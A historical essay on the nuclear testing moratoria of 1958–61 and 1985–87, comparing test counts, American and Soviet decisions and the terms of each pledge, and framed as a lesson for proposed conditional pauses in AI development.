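# The nuclear testing moratoria of 1958–61 and 1985–87, and what they show about conditional halts

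## Nuclear testing and the two halts in outline

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between July 1945 and September 1992, according to the official American list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015). The Soviet Union carried out 715 between August 1949 and October 1990, according to the official Russian list of 1996. *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a working paper by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reproduces the Russian list with a commentary. Twice in those decades testing stopped because a government had said it would refrain if its rival did. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all refrained from testing from early November 1958 to the end of August 1961. The Soviet Union stopped again from late July 1985 to late February 1987,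 while the United States continued testing in Nevada.

People who propose a pause in advanced AI development look at such cases because they often have in mind the same kind of promise, which binds a developer or country only while its rivals also hold back. In both halts, great powers made that promise about a technology they were competing to improve, and the dated test lists show what each side then did.

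### Why states tested, and why stopping might matter

Most tests served the design of new weapons. Of the 559 Soviet tests with a military purpose, 445 were for developing or improving a weapon. Designers in the 1950s could calculate how a new bomb should perform, but they could not rely on the calculation until they had tested the bomb. They could be far wrong about its yield, the energy the explosion releases, which is measured in kilotons (kt) or megatons (Mt), equivalent to thousands or millions of tons of TNT. In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb under the name Castle Bravo. It yielded 15 Mt, more than double what its designers expected and a thousand times the 15 kt yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

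Design tests did not have to be large. About 453 of the 715 Soviet tests yielded less than 20 kt, which the Natural Resources Defense Council takes as a sign that many of them, perhaps most, tried out only the "primary", the smaller first stage that sets off the rest of a hydrogen bomb.

Armed forces also wanted to know how nuclear explosions affect equipment, communications and people. In September 1954 the Soviet Union dropped a 40 kt bomb at the start of a military exercise near the village of Totskoye, with about 45,000 troops taking part. In August and September 1958 the United States fired three warheads about 300 miles above the South Atlantic to study such effects. Other tests checked whether finished weapons would work. In May 1962 an American submarine launched a Polaris missile with a live warhead as a proof test of the whole system. Safety experiments checked whether a weapon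 would stay inert in an accident, and a good result was an explosion with almost no nuclear yield. Both countries also had civil programmes that aimed to use nuclear explosions for digging reservoirs or freeing oil and gas. The first halt delayed these programmes too, and the American one, Plowshare, did not set off its first nuclear explosion until December 1961.

Stopping tests could slow the arms race. If a new kind of warhead needs a test before anyone will trust it, a state that cannot test is limited to roughly the designs it already has, and a state without nuclear weapons finds it harder to acquire ones it can trust. Governments also give up less in a halt than in disarmament, since each keeps its existing arsenal.

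A testing halt restrains only one stage of weapons development, though. Factories can keep building proven designs, and laboratories can keep doing calculations and non-nuclear experiments. A halt may also slow one side more than the other. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to promote the hydrogen bomb, argued in the 1950s that a ban would let the Soviet Union overtake the United States. Critics of a ban also pointed out that Soviet scientists might test in secret. How much a halt slows an arms race therefore depends on who is ahead when it begins and what each side does during it, neither of which can be learned from a count of explosions.

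### Fallout and the call for a standstill

Before 1954, nuclear testing mainly concerned governments and their laboratories. The Castle Bravo test that year made it a public issue. The explosion, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, spread radioactive particles over more than 11,000 square kilometres, including the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Debris from a Soviet test also drifted over Japan that year.

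Within weeks of Bravo, Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, made the first public call for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear testing. He regarded it as a first step, with wider arms agreements to follow. The US National Security Council dismissed the idea as "not practical". The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955, but as part of a general disarmament plan. It did not separate the two until June 1957, when it proposed a testing moratorium of two to three years. The United States accepted neither proposal.

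Meanwhile, public worry had shifted from fishermen to contaminated milk. Fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion, contains strontium-90, which the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. For the Baby Tooth Survey, scientists and volunteers in the United States collected children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, and they confirmed a significant build-up. Soviet scientists found levels in western Russia about as high as those in the eastern United States. The chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition against testing, and more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries signed it, including 219 Soviet scientists. American support for a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957. Strauss and Teller replied that fallout was fairly harmless at the doses Americans received, and Teller added that further tests would produce cleaner bombs.

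Fallout and the arms race are separate objections to nuclear testing, and a government can address the first without the second by moving its tests underground. In September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7 kt device called Rainier in a Nevada tunnel, and monitors detected no radioactive release. The Limited Test Ban of 1963 allowed only underground tests, which eliminated most of the fallout but let states continue their design programmes. In 1958 the Soviet Union had never tested underground, and a halt promised cleaner air as well as some restraint on weapons. By 1985 both countries had tested only underground for more than twenty years, so the case for the second halt had to rest almost entirely on the arms race.

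### The vocabulary of a halt

A moratorium, or halt, is a declared suspension of nuclear test explosions that no treaty requires, so a government can end it without withdrawing from a treaty. A halt is conditional if the government declaring it says it will last only if, or as long as, the rival also refrains from testing. A rival matches the halt, and so meets the condition, when it decides to stop testing too. The United States and Britain did this in 1958, and the United States declined to do it in 1985.

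Whether a return to testing violates a halt depends on what the government promised and until when, though people often call any return a violation. Suppose a government promises not to test before 1 January. A test on 20 December is a breach because the promise is still in force. The promise lapses on 1 January, so a test the next day breaches nothing, however unwelcome it may be. A promise also lapses if it depends on a condition that fails, for instance because the rival has gone on testing.

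Readiness is how quickly a state that has stopped testing could begin a useful series of tests. It requires a prepared site, instruments and people who know how to use them, as well as a bomb. After its last test in 1992, the United States maintained a readiness programme for underground testing. The U.S. Department of Energy explains that the programme was ordered in case the "supreme national interest" one day required a test. Staying ready does not breach a halt, but a rival that sees preparations has reason to wonder what they are for.

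### The two halts side by side

The counts below come from the two official lists. American figures include joint tests with Britain in Nevada.

| | First halt, 1958–61 | Second halt, 1985–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Who offered | Soviet Union, 31 March 1958; the United States and Britain answered with an offer of their own on 22 August | Soviet Union, with effect from 6 August 1985 |
| On what condition | That the other side stop too; the Western promise ran for one year at first | That the United States stop too; the first term ran to 1 January 1986, and Moscow then extended it |
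| Who matched | United States and Britain, from 31 October 1958 | Nobody |
| Last Soviet test before | 3 November 1958 | 25 July 1985 |
| Last American test before | 30 October 1958 | None: testing continued |
| First Soviet test after | 1 September 1961 | 26 February 1987 |
| First American test after | 15 September 1961 | None: testing continued |
| All tests up to the halt | Soviet 83, American 194 | Soviet 668, American 965 |
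| Tests in a recent year before | 1958: Soviet 34, American 77 | 1984: Soviet 27, American 20 |
| Tests during the halt | Soviet 0, American 0 | Soviet 0, American 26 |
| Tests in the rest of the year of resumption | 1961: Soviet 59, American 10 | 1987: Soviet 23, American 13 |
| Tests in the next calendar year | 1962: Soviet 79, American 98 | 1988: Soviet 16, American 15 |

Britain had carried out 21 tests by the end of 1958 and did not test again until 1 March 1962, when it held a joint test with the United States. France, which was still developing its first bomb in the late 1950s, opposed a ban and did not join the moratorium.

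The United States and the Soviet Union began the first halt on different dates. The U.S. Department of Energy describes a unilateral American moratorium from 31 October 1958, which President Eisenhower announced on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain. The Soviet Union had already paused once that year. The Soviet list shows no test between 22 March and 30 September, a period in which the United States carried out 46. Soviet testing then resumed, and the two countries carried out 50 tests between 30 September and 3 November, evidently to finish them before the halt. The last two Soviet tests, on 1 and 3 November, came after the American moratorium had begun, but Eisenhower's government kept to it anyway, and the halt held.

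The two countries did not converge in this way in 1985. Both tested on 25 July. The United States next tested on 14 August, eight days into the Soviet halt, and carried out 25 more tests before the Soviet Union tested again. American testing slowed a little, from 20 tests in 1984 to 18 in 1985 and 15 in 1986, but it stayed at 15 in 1987 and 1988, after the Soviet Union had resumed. It is therefore hard to interpret the slowdown as a response to the Soviet offer.

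The United States and Britain matched the first halt, which the Soviet Union later broke off, but neither matched the second. The first case is therefore evidence about how long a halt can last once both sides have joined it and what happens when one of them leaves, while the second is evidence about whether one side can bring the other in by going first and how long it can wait for the other to join. After the first halt, the Soviet Union carried out its 59 tests of 1961 in the nine weeks from 1 September to 4 November. They included one of 50 Mt, its largest ever, and 1961 and 1962 together account for 77% of the total yield of all Soviet tests. After the second halt, Soviet testing returned to about its old pace for the rest of 1987, then fell to 7 tests in 1989 and one in 1990.

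Some totals differ between sources, mostly because the sources count different things. By the usual definition, two or more underground explosions count as one test if they occur within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres across. The 715 Soviet tests therefore involved 969 detonations. *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website, lists 727 tests, including two more in 1956–60 than the official list, but gives only totals for each period. Johnston's Archive's *Database of nuclear tests, USSR/Russia* marks events that the official Russian lists omit.

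Published totals of American tests have grown because some tests were at first kept secret. An earlier edition of the official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States nuclear tests, July 1945–December 1991*, left out some underground tests that were still classified. In January 1986 outside analysts knew of 817 American tests up to the end of 1985, while the present list has 974 for the same period. Accounts from the 1980s may therefore put the number of American tests during the Soviet halt below 26.

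The number of tests is also a poor guide to their size. Twelve of the 77 American tests in 1958 released less energy than one ton of TNT, including the last one before the halt, which yielded 0.2 tons. Official Russian counts leave out experiments that released about a ton or less, unless they were safety tests or failures, so the Soviet zeros in the table do not rule out very small experiments with fissile material.

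## Why the rival matched the offer in 1958 and refused it in 1985

Both Soviet offers followed a run of Soviet tests, and both times American officials complained that Moscow had picked a date that suited it. In 1958 the United States stopped anyway, after finishing a large series of its own, but in 1985 it kept testing. The complaint about timing therefore cannot explain the different answers. A better explanation is that Eisenhower could address the timing by choosing a later date, while Reagan's government meant to go on testing for as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons.

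### What a starting date costs

By 1958 both countries tested in cycles (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). Each side planned and prepared a series, fired it, analysed the data and began preparing again. A state gives up little by halting while it is analysing and preparing, but a lot when a series is ready to fire.

Suppose two states each test for four months and then need eight months before they can test again, and that state A finishes a series just as state B is about to begin one. If both stop that day for six months, B loses a whole series and A loses nothing. If B instead agrees to start the six-month halt four months later, it can finish its series and collect its data first. B would then lose nothing, and A would lose the first two months of its next series. So the state that receives an offer can undo the disadvantage by bargaining over the date.

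The date also matters less in a longer halt. If A and B stop for three years, each loses three series, whichever day they choose. So an official who objects strongly to the date of an offer usually assumes that the halt will be short, or that the tests he is about to lose are worth more than the ones his rival will lose later.

### 1958: accepting the offer on a later date

The Central Intelligence Agency had expected a Soviet offer for months before it came, and officials in Washington were already arguing about how a halt would affect the American lead. On 21 March 1958 Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, set out the Pentagon's view for a panel on stopping tests, chaired by Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban. Quarles wrote that American weapons gave more yield for their weight, used scarce nuclear material more efficiently and were more flexible than Soviet ones. He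 expected the gap to narrow if both sides went on testing. Even so, he argued that a halt would put the United States at a distinct disadvantage unless it came with wider arms agreements and a working inspection system.

Quarles objected to a halt partly because the United States would have to limit its research and abandon some programmes. That would be an absolute loss, even if a halt also kept further testing from narrowing the American lead. His insistence on inspection suggests he also worried that the Soviet Union might go on catching up in secret while the American laboratories stood still. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought a pause would favour the United States because it was ahead. The two men disagreed less about who was ahead than about what would happen to the lead once testing stopped, which nobody could settle in advance.

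The Soviet decree of 31 March came ten days after Quarles's memorandum. The Soviet Union had just finished a test series, and the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific, HARDTACK I. Eisenhower was angry. He wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, on 8 April that Moscow had put its promise not to test in "bold headlines" and its freedom to test again in "small type". The terms did leave the Soviet Union free to resume if HARDTACK I went ahead, so Eisenhower would have had to cancel a series he had announced long before to hold Moscow to its promise.

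The Soviet offer to stop testing initially led Eisenhower to expand American testing. He went ahead with HARDTACK I and told the Atomic Energy Commission to add more tests to it. McDonnell explains this as a sign that the offer interested him, since the laboratories needed to collect as much data as they could before a pause that might follow.

The State Department came to support a halt mainly for political and diplomatic reasons. In January Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, proposed a network of control posts with instruments to detect explosions. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, rejected the idea. Stassen resigned the next month. McDonnell thinks that his departure made it easier for Dulles to consider a halt, since Stassen had become a pariah in the administration and nobody wanted to be seen agreeing with him.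 By 30 April Dulles was telling Eisenhower that testing made the United States look militaristic abroad, and that foreign opposition to American tests shielded the Soviet Union from pressure to accept American proposals. On this view, continued testing did diplomatic harm that the Pentagon's comparison of weapons left out.

Eisenhower heard the final arguments at the White House on 18 August, the last day of HARDTACK I. Quarles said a suspension would be a military disadvantage unless the political gains outweighed it, which left Eisenhower free to decide that they did. Killian repeated that a pause would favour the side in the lead. Eisenhower said some opponents were considering only military and technical matters, not the country's political position in the world, and he approved a slightly revised version of the State Department's plan. He announced it on 22 August, with the halt to begin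 on 31 October.

This answer dealt with the objection he had raised in April. The United States had its HARDTACK I data and ten more weeks to test, which it used for a second series, HARDTACK II, in Nevada. Some of those shots were meant to test how well seismographs could tell an underground explosion from a small earthquake, and the results later made a ban look harder to police. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in the same interval, by McDonnell's count, before the two in early November. Eisenhower overlooked those two partly because the rush to test up to 31 October had meant, as he told Dulles, "more testing than thinking". Laboratories on both sides had months of results to work through, so neither side gave up much by not testing through the first winter.

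Eisenhower was also more hopeful about detecting secret tests than his successors would be. According to McDonnell, when the halt began, American scientists broadly agreed that seismographs could be made to detect nuclear explosions reliably with few or no on-site inspections. Quarles's fear of hidden Soviet progress was therefore less persuasive in August 1958 than it would have been a few months later.

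### Why the side thought to be behind offered first

When the 1958 halt began, the United States had carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union. If Killian was right that a halt preserves a lead, the Soviet Union was offering to remain permanently behind, which is hard to reconcile with the common American suspicion that the offer was a trick.

Khrushchev offered to stop testing just after a Soviet series had ended. An offer timed this way benefits the state that makes it whether or not the rival accepts. If Eisenhower had stopped at once, he would have given up HARDTACK I, while the Soviet Union would have given up nothing until its next series was ready. When he went ahead instead, Moscow could blame him for the tests and was free to resume its own, as it did on 30 September. Khrushchev could therefore think the offer worth making even if he did not believe that a permanent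 freeze would favour his country.

He may have believed it anyway. A state that is behind can gain from a freeze if its rival is about to pull further ahead, and Quarles's list of American programmes that a halt would stop gave the Soviet side some reason to expect that. American experts disagreed about which side would gain. McDonnell thinks this uncertainty helped bring about the halt, because it is easier to join an arrangement when nobody can show that it means losing. He draws mainly on American papers, though, and writes much more about how officials in Washington judged the offer than about why Khrushchev made it.

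The Soviet Union's later conduct is also evidence that the offer was more than a trick of timing. A country that halts testing after a test series gives up nothing for some months, but a great deal after that. The Soviet Union did not test for nearly three years after 3 November 1958, far longer than it needed to analyze its autumn results. Favorable timing can explain why Moscow made the offer in March, but not why it kept to the halt through 1959 and 1960.

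### 1985: the offer and the Nevada invitation

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, first raised a testing halt privately, in a letter to Reagan of 10 June. He proposed that the two countries bring the unratified treaties of 1974 and 1976 into effect, resume talks with Britain on a complete test ban, and introduce a moratorium among all the nuclear powers as soon as possible. The proposal came late in the long letter, after several pages complaining about American plans for weapons in space. Shultz passed the letter on to Reagan, remarking in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that at first glance it contained nothing particularly new.

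Reagan had still not answered Gorbachev's letter by 18 July 1985. In a memorandum of that date, *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*, Matlock (1985), the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, listed it as one of two letters from Gorbachev awaiting a reply. He also mentioned that the State Department was preparing an invitation for Soviet experts to visit the American test site.

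Gorbachev wrote again on 28 July, this time proposing that the halt begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It would continue past 1 January if the United States joined it. The Soviet news agency TASS published the offer the next day. In a statement in the United Nations records, the Soviet Union defended the offer with the usual argument that ending tests would slow the arms race.

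The White House announced its test-site invitation on 29 July, shortly before the Soviet Union announced its halt. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, describe how officials who had received Gorbachev's letter hurried to issue the invitation "as a counter to the Soviet ploy", in the words of a State Department paper. Reagan had already proposed exchanges of test-site visits at the United Nations in September 1984, so the idea predated the halt, but the Americans timed the announcement to compete with it.

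The invitation also did not address Gorbachev's proposal to halt testing. Foreign experts who measure an explosion at its source can learn to estimate yields better, which helps to police a treaty that limits the size of tests, such as the Threshold Test Ban, but does nothing to bring about a halt. TASS called the invitation a distraction. Gorbachev made the same objection privately in a letter of 12 September, writing that tests in front of observers would still be an arms race.

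Moscow was slow to treat the American answer as final. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985) reports that on 1 August the deputy foreign minister, Georgi Kornienko, pointed out that Washington had not formally refused and hoped that it "has not yet said its last word". Officials in Washington kept looking for something to offer short of a halt. On 14 August Reagan asked the Defense Department and the military chiefs to consider other steps on limiting tests. A draft letter from Shultz to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)*, goes further than the public position. It proposes visits to both test sites and, if these succeeded, ratification of the treaties of 1974 and 1976, followed by talks on a limit below 150 kt.

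### The American reasons for refusing

Reagan explained the refusal to reporters in August 1985 by saying that the Soviets had no more tests to do and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. Officials were more cautious in a reply to Gorbachev that they drafted for him that month. The draft, held in the Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence*, refers to an "apparent acceleration and completion" of the Soviet Union's essential testing for 1985.

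The draft's claim that Moscow had finished its essential work for the year differs from Reagan's claim that it had no more reason to test. If the draft's claim was right, Moscow would have given up very little by halting until 1 January, and Washington had good reason to be wary of the offer. That argument was strong only against the initial five-month halt, while Reagan's would have justified refusing a halt of any length. But the Soviet Union plainly still had reasons to test. At its 1984 pace, it would have forgone about 11 tests in five months, and it returned to roughly that pace when it resumed testing in 1987.

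The two countries were also at different points in renewing their weapons. In October 1981 Reagan had announced a modernisation programme that revived the B-1 bomber and included the new MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. The Soviet programme had begun in the late 1970s and, as Bidgood and Revill describe, had slowed sharply by 1985, with only one new strategic missile programme started in the 1980s. Many in Washington saw the offer as an attempt to freeze testing while the Soviet Union was ahead in the cycle. Reagan did hint at an answer like Eisenhower's, to finish first and then stop. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reports him saying that the United States would join a permanent ban once it could match Moscow militarily, but a White House spokesman said at once that this was not a new initiative. Unlike Eisenhower, who had named a day ten weeks ahead, Reagan named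 a condition that his own government would judge, in the middle of a programme that would take years.

One part of American research depended on continued testing, so changing the dates of a halt would not have solved the problem. Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to build defences in space against ballistic missiles, and some of the proposed weapons drew their power from nuclear explosions. In late December 1985 the United States fired a device called Goldstone in Nevada. According to Time, the test was meant to channel the energy of the explosion into an X-ray beam strong enough to destroy a missile. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted more such experiments. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev had designed the halt to prevent them, and there is some Soviet evidence for this. A paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit noted that limits on testing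 could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons. By September 1985 Reagan had already decided not to trade the initiative for Soviet cuts in weapons, so he was unlikely to accept a halt that threatened it.

The way Gorbachev made his offer hurt it too. He published it almost as soon as he delivered it, which Matlock later called the usual Soviet procedure when Moscow did not expect an agreement. People in the administration called it a "grandstand call", and the draft reply to Gorbachev said the announcement seemed better suited to propaganda than to negotiation. The publicity probably made the refusal quicker and colder, but it is less likely to have decided the matter, because the request for a moratorium in the private June letter had got no further.

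Matlock adds a reason that links the two halts. In memoirs quoted by Bidgood and Revill, he recalls that many officials distrusted any moratorium without verification, and that they were thinking of Khrushchev, who had begun one in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. They were determined "never to be taken in again". If he is right, the way the first halt ended led officials to want inspections behind a promise that might have been enough for Eisenhower. Matlock was there and worked on the question, which makes him a good witness to the mood. But he published the book in 2004, and the draft reply of August 1985, which he helped to write, gives other reasons: the timing, the publicity and the limits of monitoring. It does not mention 1961, though an official letter to a new Soviet leader would perhaps have left out an old grievance in any case. The memory of 1961 seems to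 have strengthened a decision that officials also had other reasons to make.

Gorbachev soon gave Washington a chance to show how much verification mattered. On 5 December he wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined the halt, American inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. The offer was vague, but Soviet governments had long resisted such inspections. Time reported that it persuaded Reagan to reconsider his flat refusal to discuss a test ban. In mid-December 46 senators, 12 of them Republicans, urged him to resume negotiations. Reagan sent Gorbachev a letter, which White House aides described as conciliatory, suggesting that American and Soviet experts meet to discuss verification.

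Reagan did not offer to stop testing. In National Security Decision Directive 203, a formal presidential instruction of 23 December 1985 on how to respond to Gorbachev's latest proposal, he concluded that as long as the United States and its allies had to rely on nuclear weapons for their security, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". He instructed the government to repeat the Nevada invitation and offer talks on verification, aimed at making the treaties of 1974 and 1976 enforceable.

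The directive is the clearest evidence of why Reagan refused. If verification had been the main obstacle, an offer of inspectors should have made a halt possible, at least in principle. Reagan instead treated better verification as a way to regulate tests that would continue. Removing the doubts about Soviet cheating would not have changed his answer, although the doubts were genuine and the August draft says that neither country could yet monitor a meaningful limit on testing with enough confidence. Eisenhower's Pentagon also believed that tests were useful, but in 1958 Eisenhower judged the political gains of a halt to be worth the loss, and in 1985 Reagan did not.

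### Whether the offers were meant

American officials called both offers propaganda, meaning that Moscow wanted credit for proposing a halt and did not expect, or perhaps even want, the United States to accept. The timing of the offers supports this view, as do the headlines in 1958 and the Hiroshima anniversary in 1985. But Moscow could have used the offers as propaganda and still been glad to see them accepted. If Gorbachev hoped to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, his reason for the halt was selfish, but it also gave him a strong reason to want the Americans to join, since only a mutual halt would have stopped the tests in Nevada.

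In 1958 the United States accepted the offer, and the Soviet Union then stopped testing. That is fairly good evidence that Khrushchev meant the offer, at least for the time being, but little evidence of how long he intended to keep his word. The Americans were also concerned with propaganda. In February 1959 Douglas Dillon, a State Department official, told a White House meeting that he no longer expected an acceptable treaty and that the aim now was to avoid blame for the failure.

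Nobody accepted Gorbachev's offer in 1985, so the evidence of whether he meant it has to come from what else he said and did. He had proposed a moratorium in private seven weeks before he announced one, though without a date and for all nuclear powers together. He went on arguing for it in private after the refusal. In his letter of 12 September, he conceded that tests matter for keeping existing weapons effective as well as for developing new ones, and gave this as the reason to stop them. He would not have needed that argument if he had made the offer only for publicity. He then added inspections to the offer and kept extending the halt after its first term ran out, by which time it was preventing tests he would otherwise have carried out.

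Gorbachev also had domestic reasons to stop testing. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, put Soviet military spending at 20 or 30 per cent of the economy and trace his wish for calmer relations to the needs of reform at home. A halt to testing would probably have saved little money by itself, but it might have been an easy first step towards calmer relations.

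Another Gorbachev proposal, his January 1986 plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, shows why the charge of propaganda is hard to settle. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) traces the plan to a small group around Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, and the same Kornienko who had spoken to the press about the test halt. According to Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer Andrey Grachev, its drafters thought the chance that Washington would accept was close to zero, and valued the plan for the negotiating position and the publicity. Gorbachev thought Reagan might agree. The drafters need not have had the same motives in the test halt, but the plan suggests that whether "the Soviet Union" meant an offer may depend on which Soviet officials one has in mind.

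Washington was similarly divided. When Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, gave Reagan the August draft reply, he argued that private talks might solve the verification problem, and that if Gorbachev refused them, the American public position would be stronger. The offer would therefore be useful to Washington whether or not Moscow accepted it, and American officials objected to the Soviet halt because it was useful to Moscow in the same way.

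In April 1986 Gorbachev complained to visiting members of Congress that people kept dismissing his proposals as propaganda, and asked why they did not "catch Gorbachev at his word". The United States could have done so by joining the test halt. Joining for the first term would have meant giving up the nine tests that, according to the official lists, it carried out between 6 August and the end of 1985. If the Soviet Union had then gone back to testing on 1 January, Reagan could have resumed after a five-month delay, with evidence about Gorbachev's intentions. His government was unwilling to accept even that, partly because it wanted the tests and partly, one suspects, because a president who has stopped for five months finds it politically awkward to start again.

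## What was promised in 1958–61 and what counted as a breach

In the first halt, the American, British and Soviet governments had no common text. Each made its own declarations, in different terms and for different lengths of time. From January 1960 the United States was no longer promising not to test, but it continued to refrain. Whether an explosion broke a promise therefore depends on which government set it off and what that government had last promised.

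| Date | Government | What it promised | What would end the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | Soviet Union | To stop all nuclear weapon tests | Further American or British tests |
| 22 August 1958 | United States, with Britain | To stop for one year from the opening of treaty talks on 31 October | The end of the year, or a Soviet test |
| 26 August 1959 | United States | To refrain for two more months | The end of 31 December 1959 |
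| 27 August 1959 | Britain | To refrain while the Geneva talks remained useful | A judgement that they no longer were |
| 28 August 1959 | Soviet Union | To refrain as long as the Western powers did | A Western test |
| 29 December 1959 | United States | To announce any return to testing in advance | No end stated |

### From a one-year halt to a promise of notice

In its decree of March 1958, which McDonnell quotes, the Soviet Union decided to "discontinue unilaterally" tests of any kind. That promise lapsed within weeks, when the United States began HARDTACK I. Khrushchev did not renew it when he answered Eisenhower's offer of 22 August. In the foreword to Ogle's official history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, writes that Khrushchev agreed to the date for opening treaty talks "but not to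 a moratorium". When the American halt began on 31 October, only the Western governments had a promise in force.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how Eisenhower had offered to stop testing for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. According to Foster, the halt could then continue from year to year, depending on progress in other areas. Eisenhower explained this second condition in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, where he held that stopping tests "is not, in itself, a measure of disarmament" and mattered only if it led to agreements on issues such as the production of fissile material. He could therefore decline to renew the halt even if the Soviet Union had not tested.

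By August 1959 the negotiators in Geneva were still far from a treaty. The United States extended its promise by two months to avoid cutting the talks short, and Britain and the Soviet Union followed with pledges that had no fixed end. On paper the Soviet pledge was now much more demanding than the American one, because it bound the Soviet Union until a Western government tested, whereas the United States would be free to test on 1 January 1960 whatever the Soviet Union did. The wording also suited Moscow, since the first Western government to test would release the Soviet Union from its pledge and take the blame.

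A promise with an end date has to be renewed, and each renewal gives opponents of a halt another chance to end it. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took that chance in November. *U.S. A-Test Ban*, a press report, quotes him saying on television that he would accept a short extension into 1960 if the talks continued, but only on a "week-to-week basis". The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, from the weeks before the deadline, records Secretary of State Christian Herter telling colleagues that the main problem was what to do after the first of the year.

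Eisenhower met his advisers in Augusta, Georgia, on 29 December and decided what to do about the halt. TIME's *The Atom* (1960) reports that the advisers were unusually united in thinking that the talks should go on but that the United States should not promise to extend the halt. Herter, an early supporter of the halt, now thought it was helping the Soviet Union. McCone read out a Soviet scientist's attack on the honesty of the Western experts at Geneva, which visibly angered Eisenhower. The group then drafted a statement together.

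In the resulting *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire on 31 December, that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", and that it would not do so "without announcing our intention in advance". He did not say how much notice he would give. He added that work on weapons would continue, including "laboratory-type experimentation". An internal draft by Bankhardt (1959), written the next day, summarises the decision as one not to extend the moratorium.

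McDonnell thinks this policy mirrored the Soviet position since August, but the two differed slightly. The Soviet Union had made a conditional promise not to test, while the United States had promised only to announce that it was resuming tests before it did so. The formal American promise not to test had covered 14 months, and the United States then went another 20 months without testing or renewing that promise. For most of the first halt, the United States refrained from testing because of a decision that Eisenhower, and later Kennedy, could have reversed on any day with an announcement.

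### The halt within a treaty

In 1960 the governments discussed a different kind of moratorium, which would have covered only small underground tests. On 11 February Eisenhower proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space, and underground if they produced a seismic signal of magnitude 4.75 or more. He left out smaller underground tests because they were too hard to tell from earthquakes. In March Khrushchev accepted the outline and suggested that both sides also refrain from the smaller tests, without inspection, for four or five years. According to McDonnell, Eisenhower agreed to the idea but wanted it to last two years.

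According to a chronology TIME published in 1963, the West refused the March proposal because it lacked adequate controls. McDonnell's account is more detailed and is consistent with that of Burr and Montford, who describe an agreement on the general scheme that spring. The heads of government, who were to meet in Paris in May, still had to settle how many inspections each country would accept and how long the small-test moratorium would last. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement.

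The small-test moratorium was to accompany a treaty that nobody signed, so it never bound either side. McDonnell's statement that Eisenhower "once again extended the moratorium" by accepting the two years therefore seems too strong. John Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, wrote privately to Eisenhower on 30 March that he would carry out in good faith any moratorium that ran past the end of Eisenhower's term. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, he inherited only the promise to give notice.

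### The Soviet tests of November 1958

The Soviet tests of 1 and 3 November 1958, just after the American halt began, broke no Soviet promise, because none was in force. McDonnell nevertheless calls them technical breaches of the moratorium agreement. The American halt was conditional on the Soviet Union not testing, so within a week of stopping, Eisenhower was free to resume.

Eisenhower replied in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the United States would continue its suspension "for the time being", and that he understood Britain would too. He would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon make "a corresponding renunciation". The phrase suggests that he too thought Moscow had not yet renounced anything.

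The Soviet Union seems not to have renounced testing in words until August 1959. It simply stopped testing, and Eisenhower accepted that in place of a pledge. The episode shows how a conditional halt can continue after its condition has failed. The side released from its commitment keeps to the halt anyway, says so in public, and gives the other side a short time to comply. Under a treaty, Eisenhower would have had to decide whether to call the Soviet tests a violation.

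### The French tests

France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. It had refused to join the halt, so it broke no promise, but its tests complicated the Soviet promise.

Moscow had promised not to test as long as the Western powers refrained. France was a Western power and a NATO ally of the United States and Britain, and Soviet officials argued that its tests could serve the whole alliance. On that reading, the condition failed when France tested in February 1960, and the Soviet Union was free to test from then on. McDonnell, however, paraphrases the pledge as depending only on the United States and Britain. The circumstances favour his reading, because the Soviet government was responding to American and British declarations made in the previous two days, and these three countries were the ones negotiating in Geneva.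 France's plans were already known in August 1959, so the Soviet government could have named France if it had wanted its promise to depend on them.

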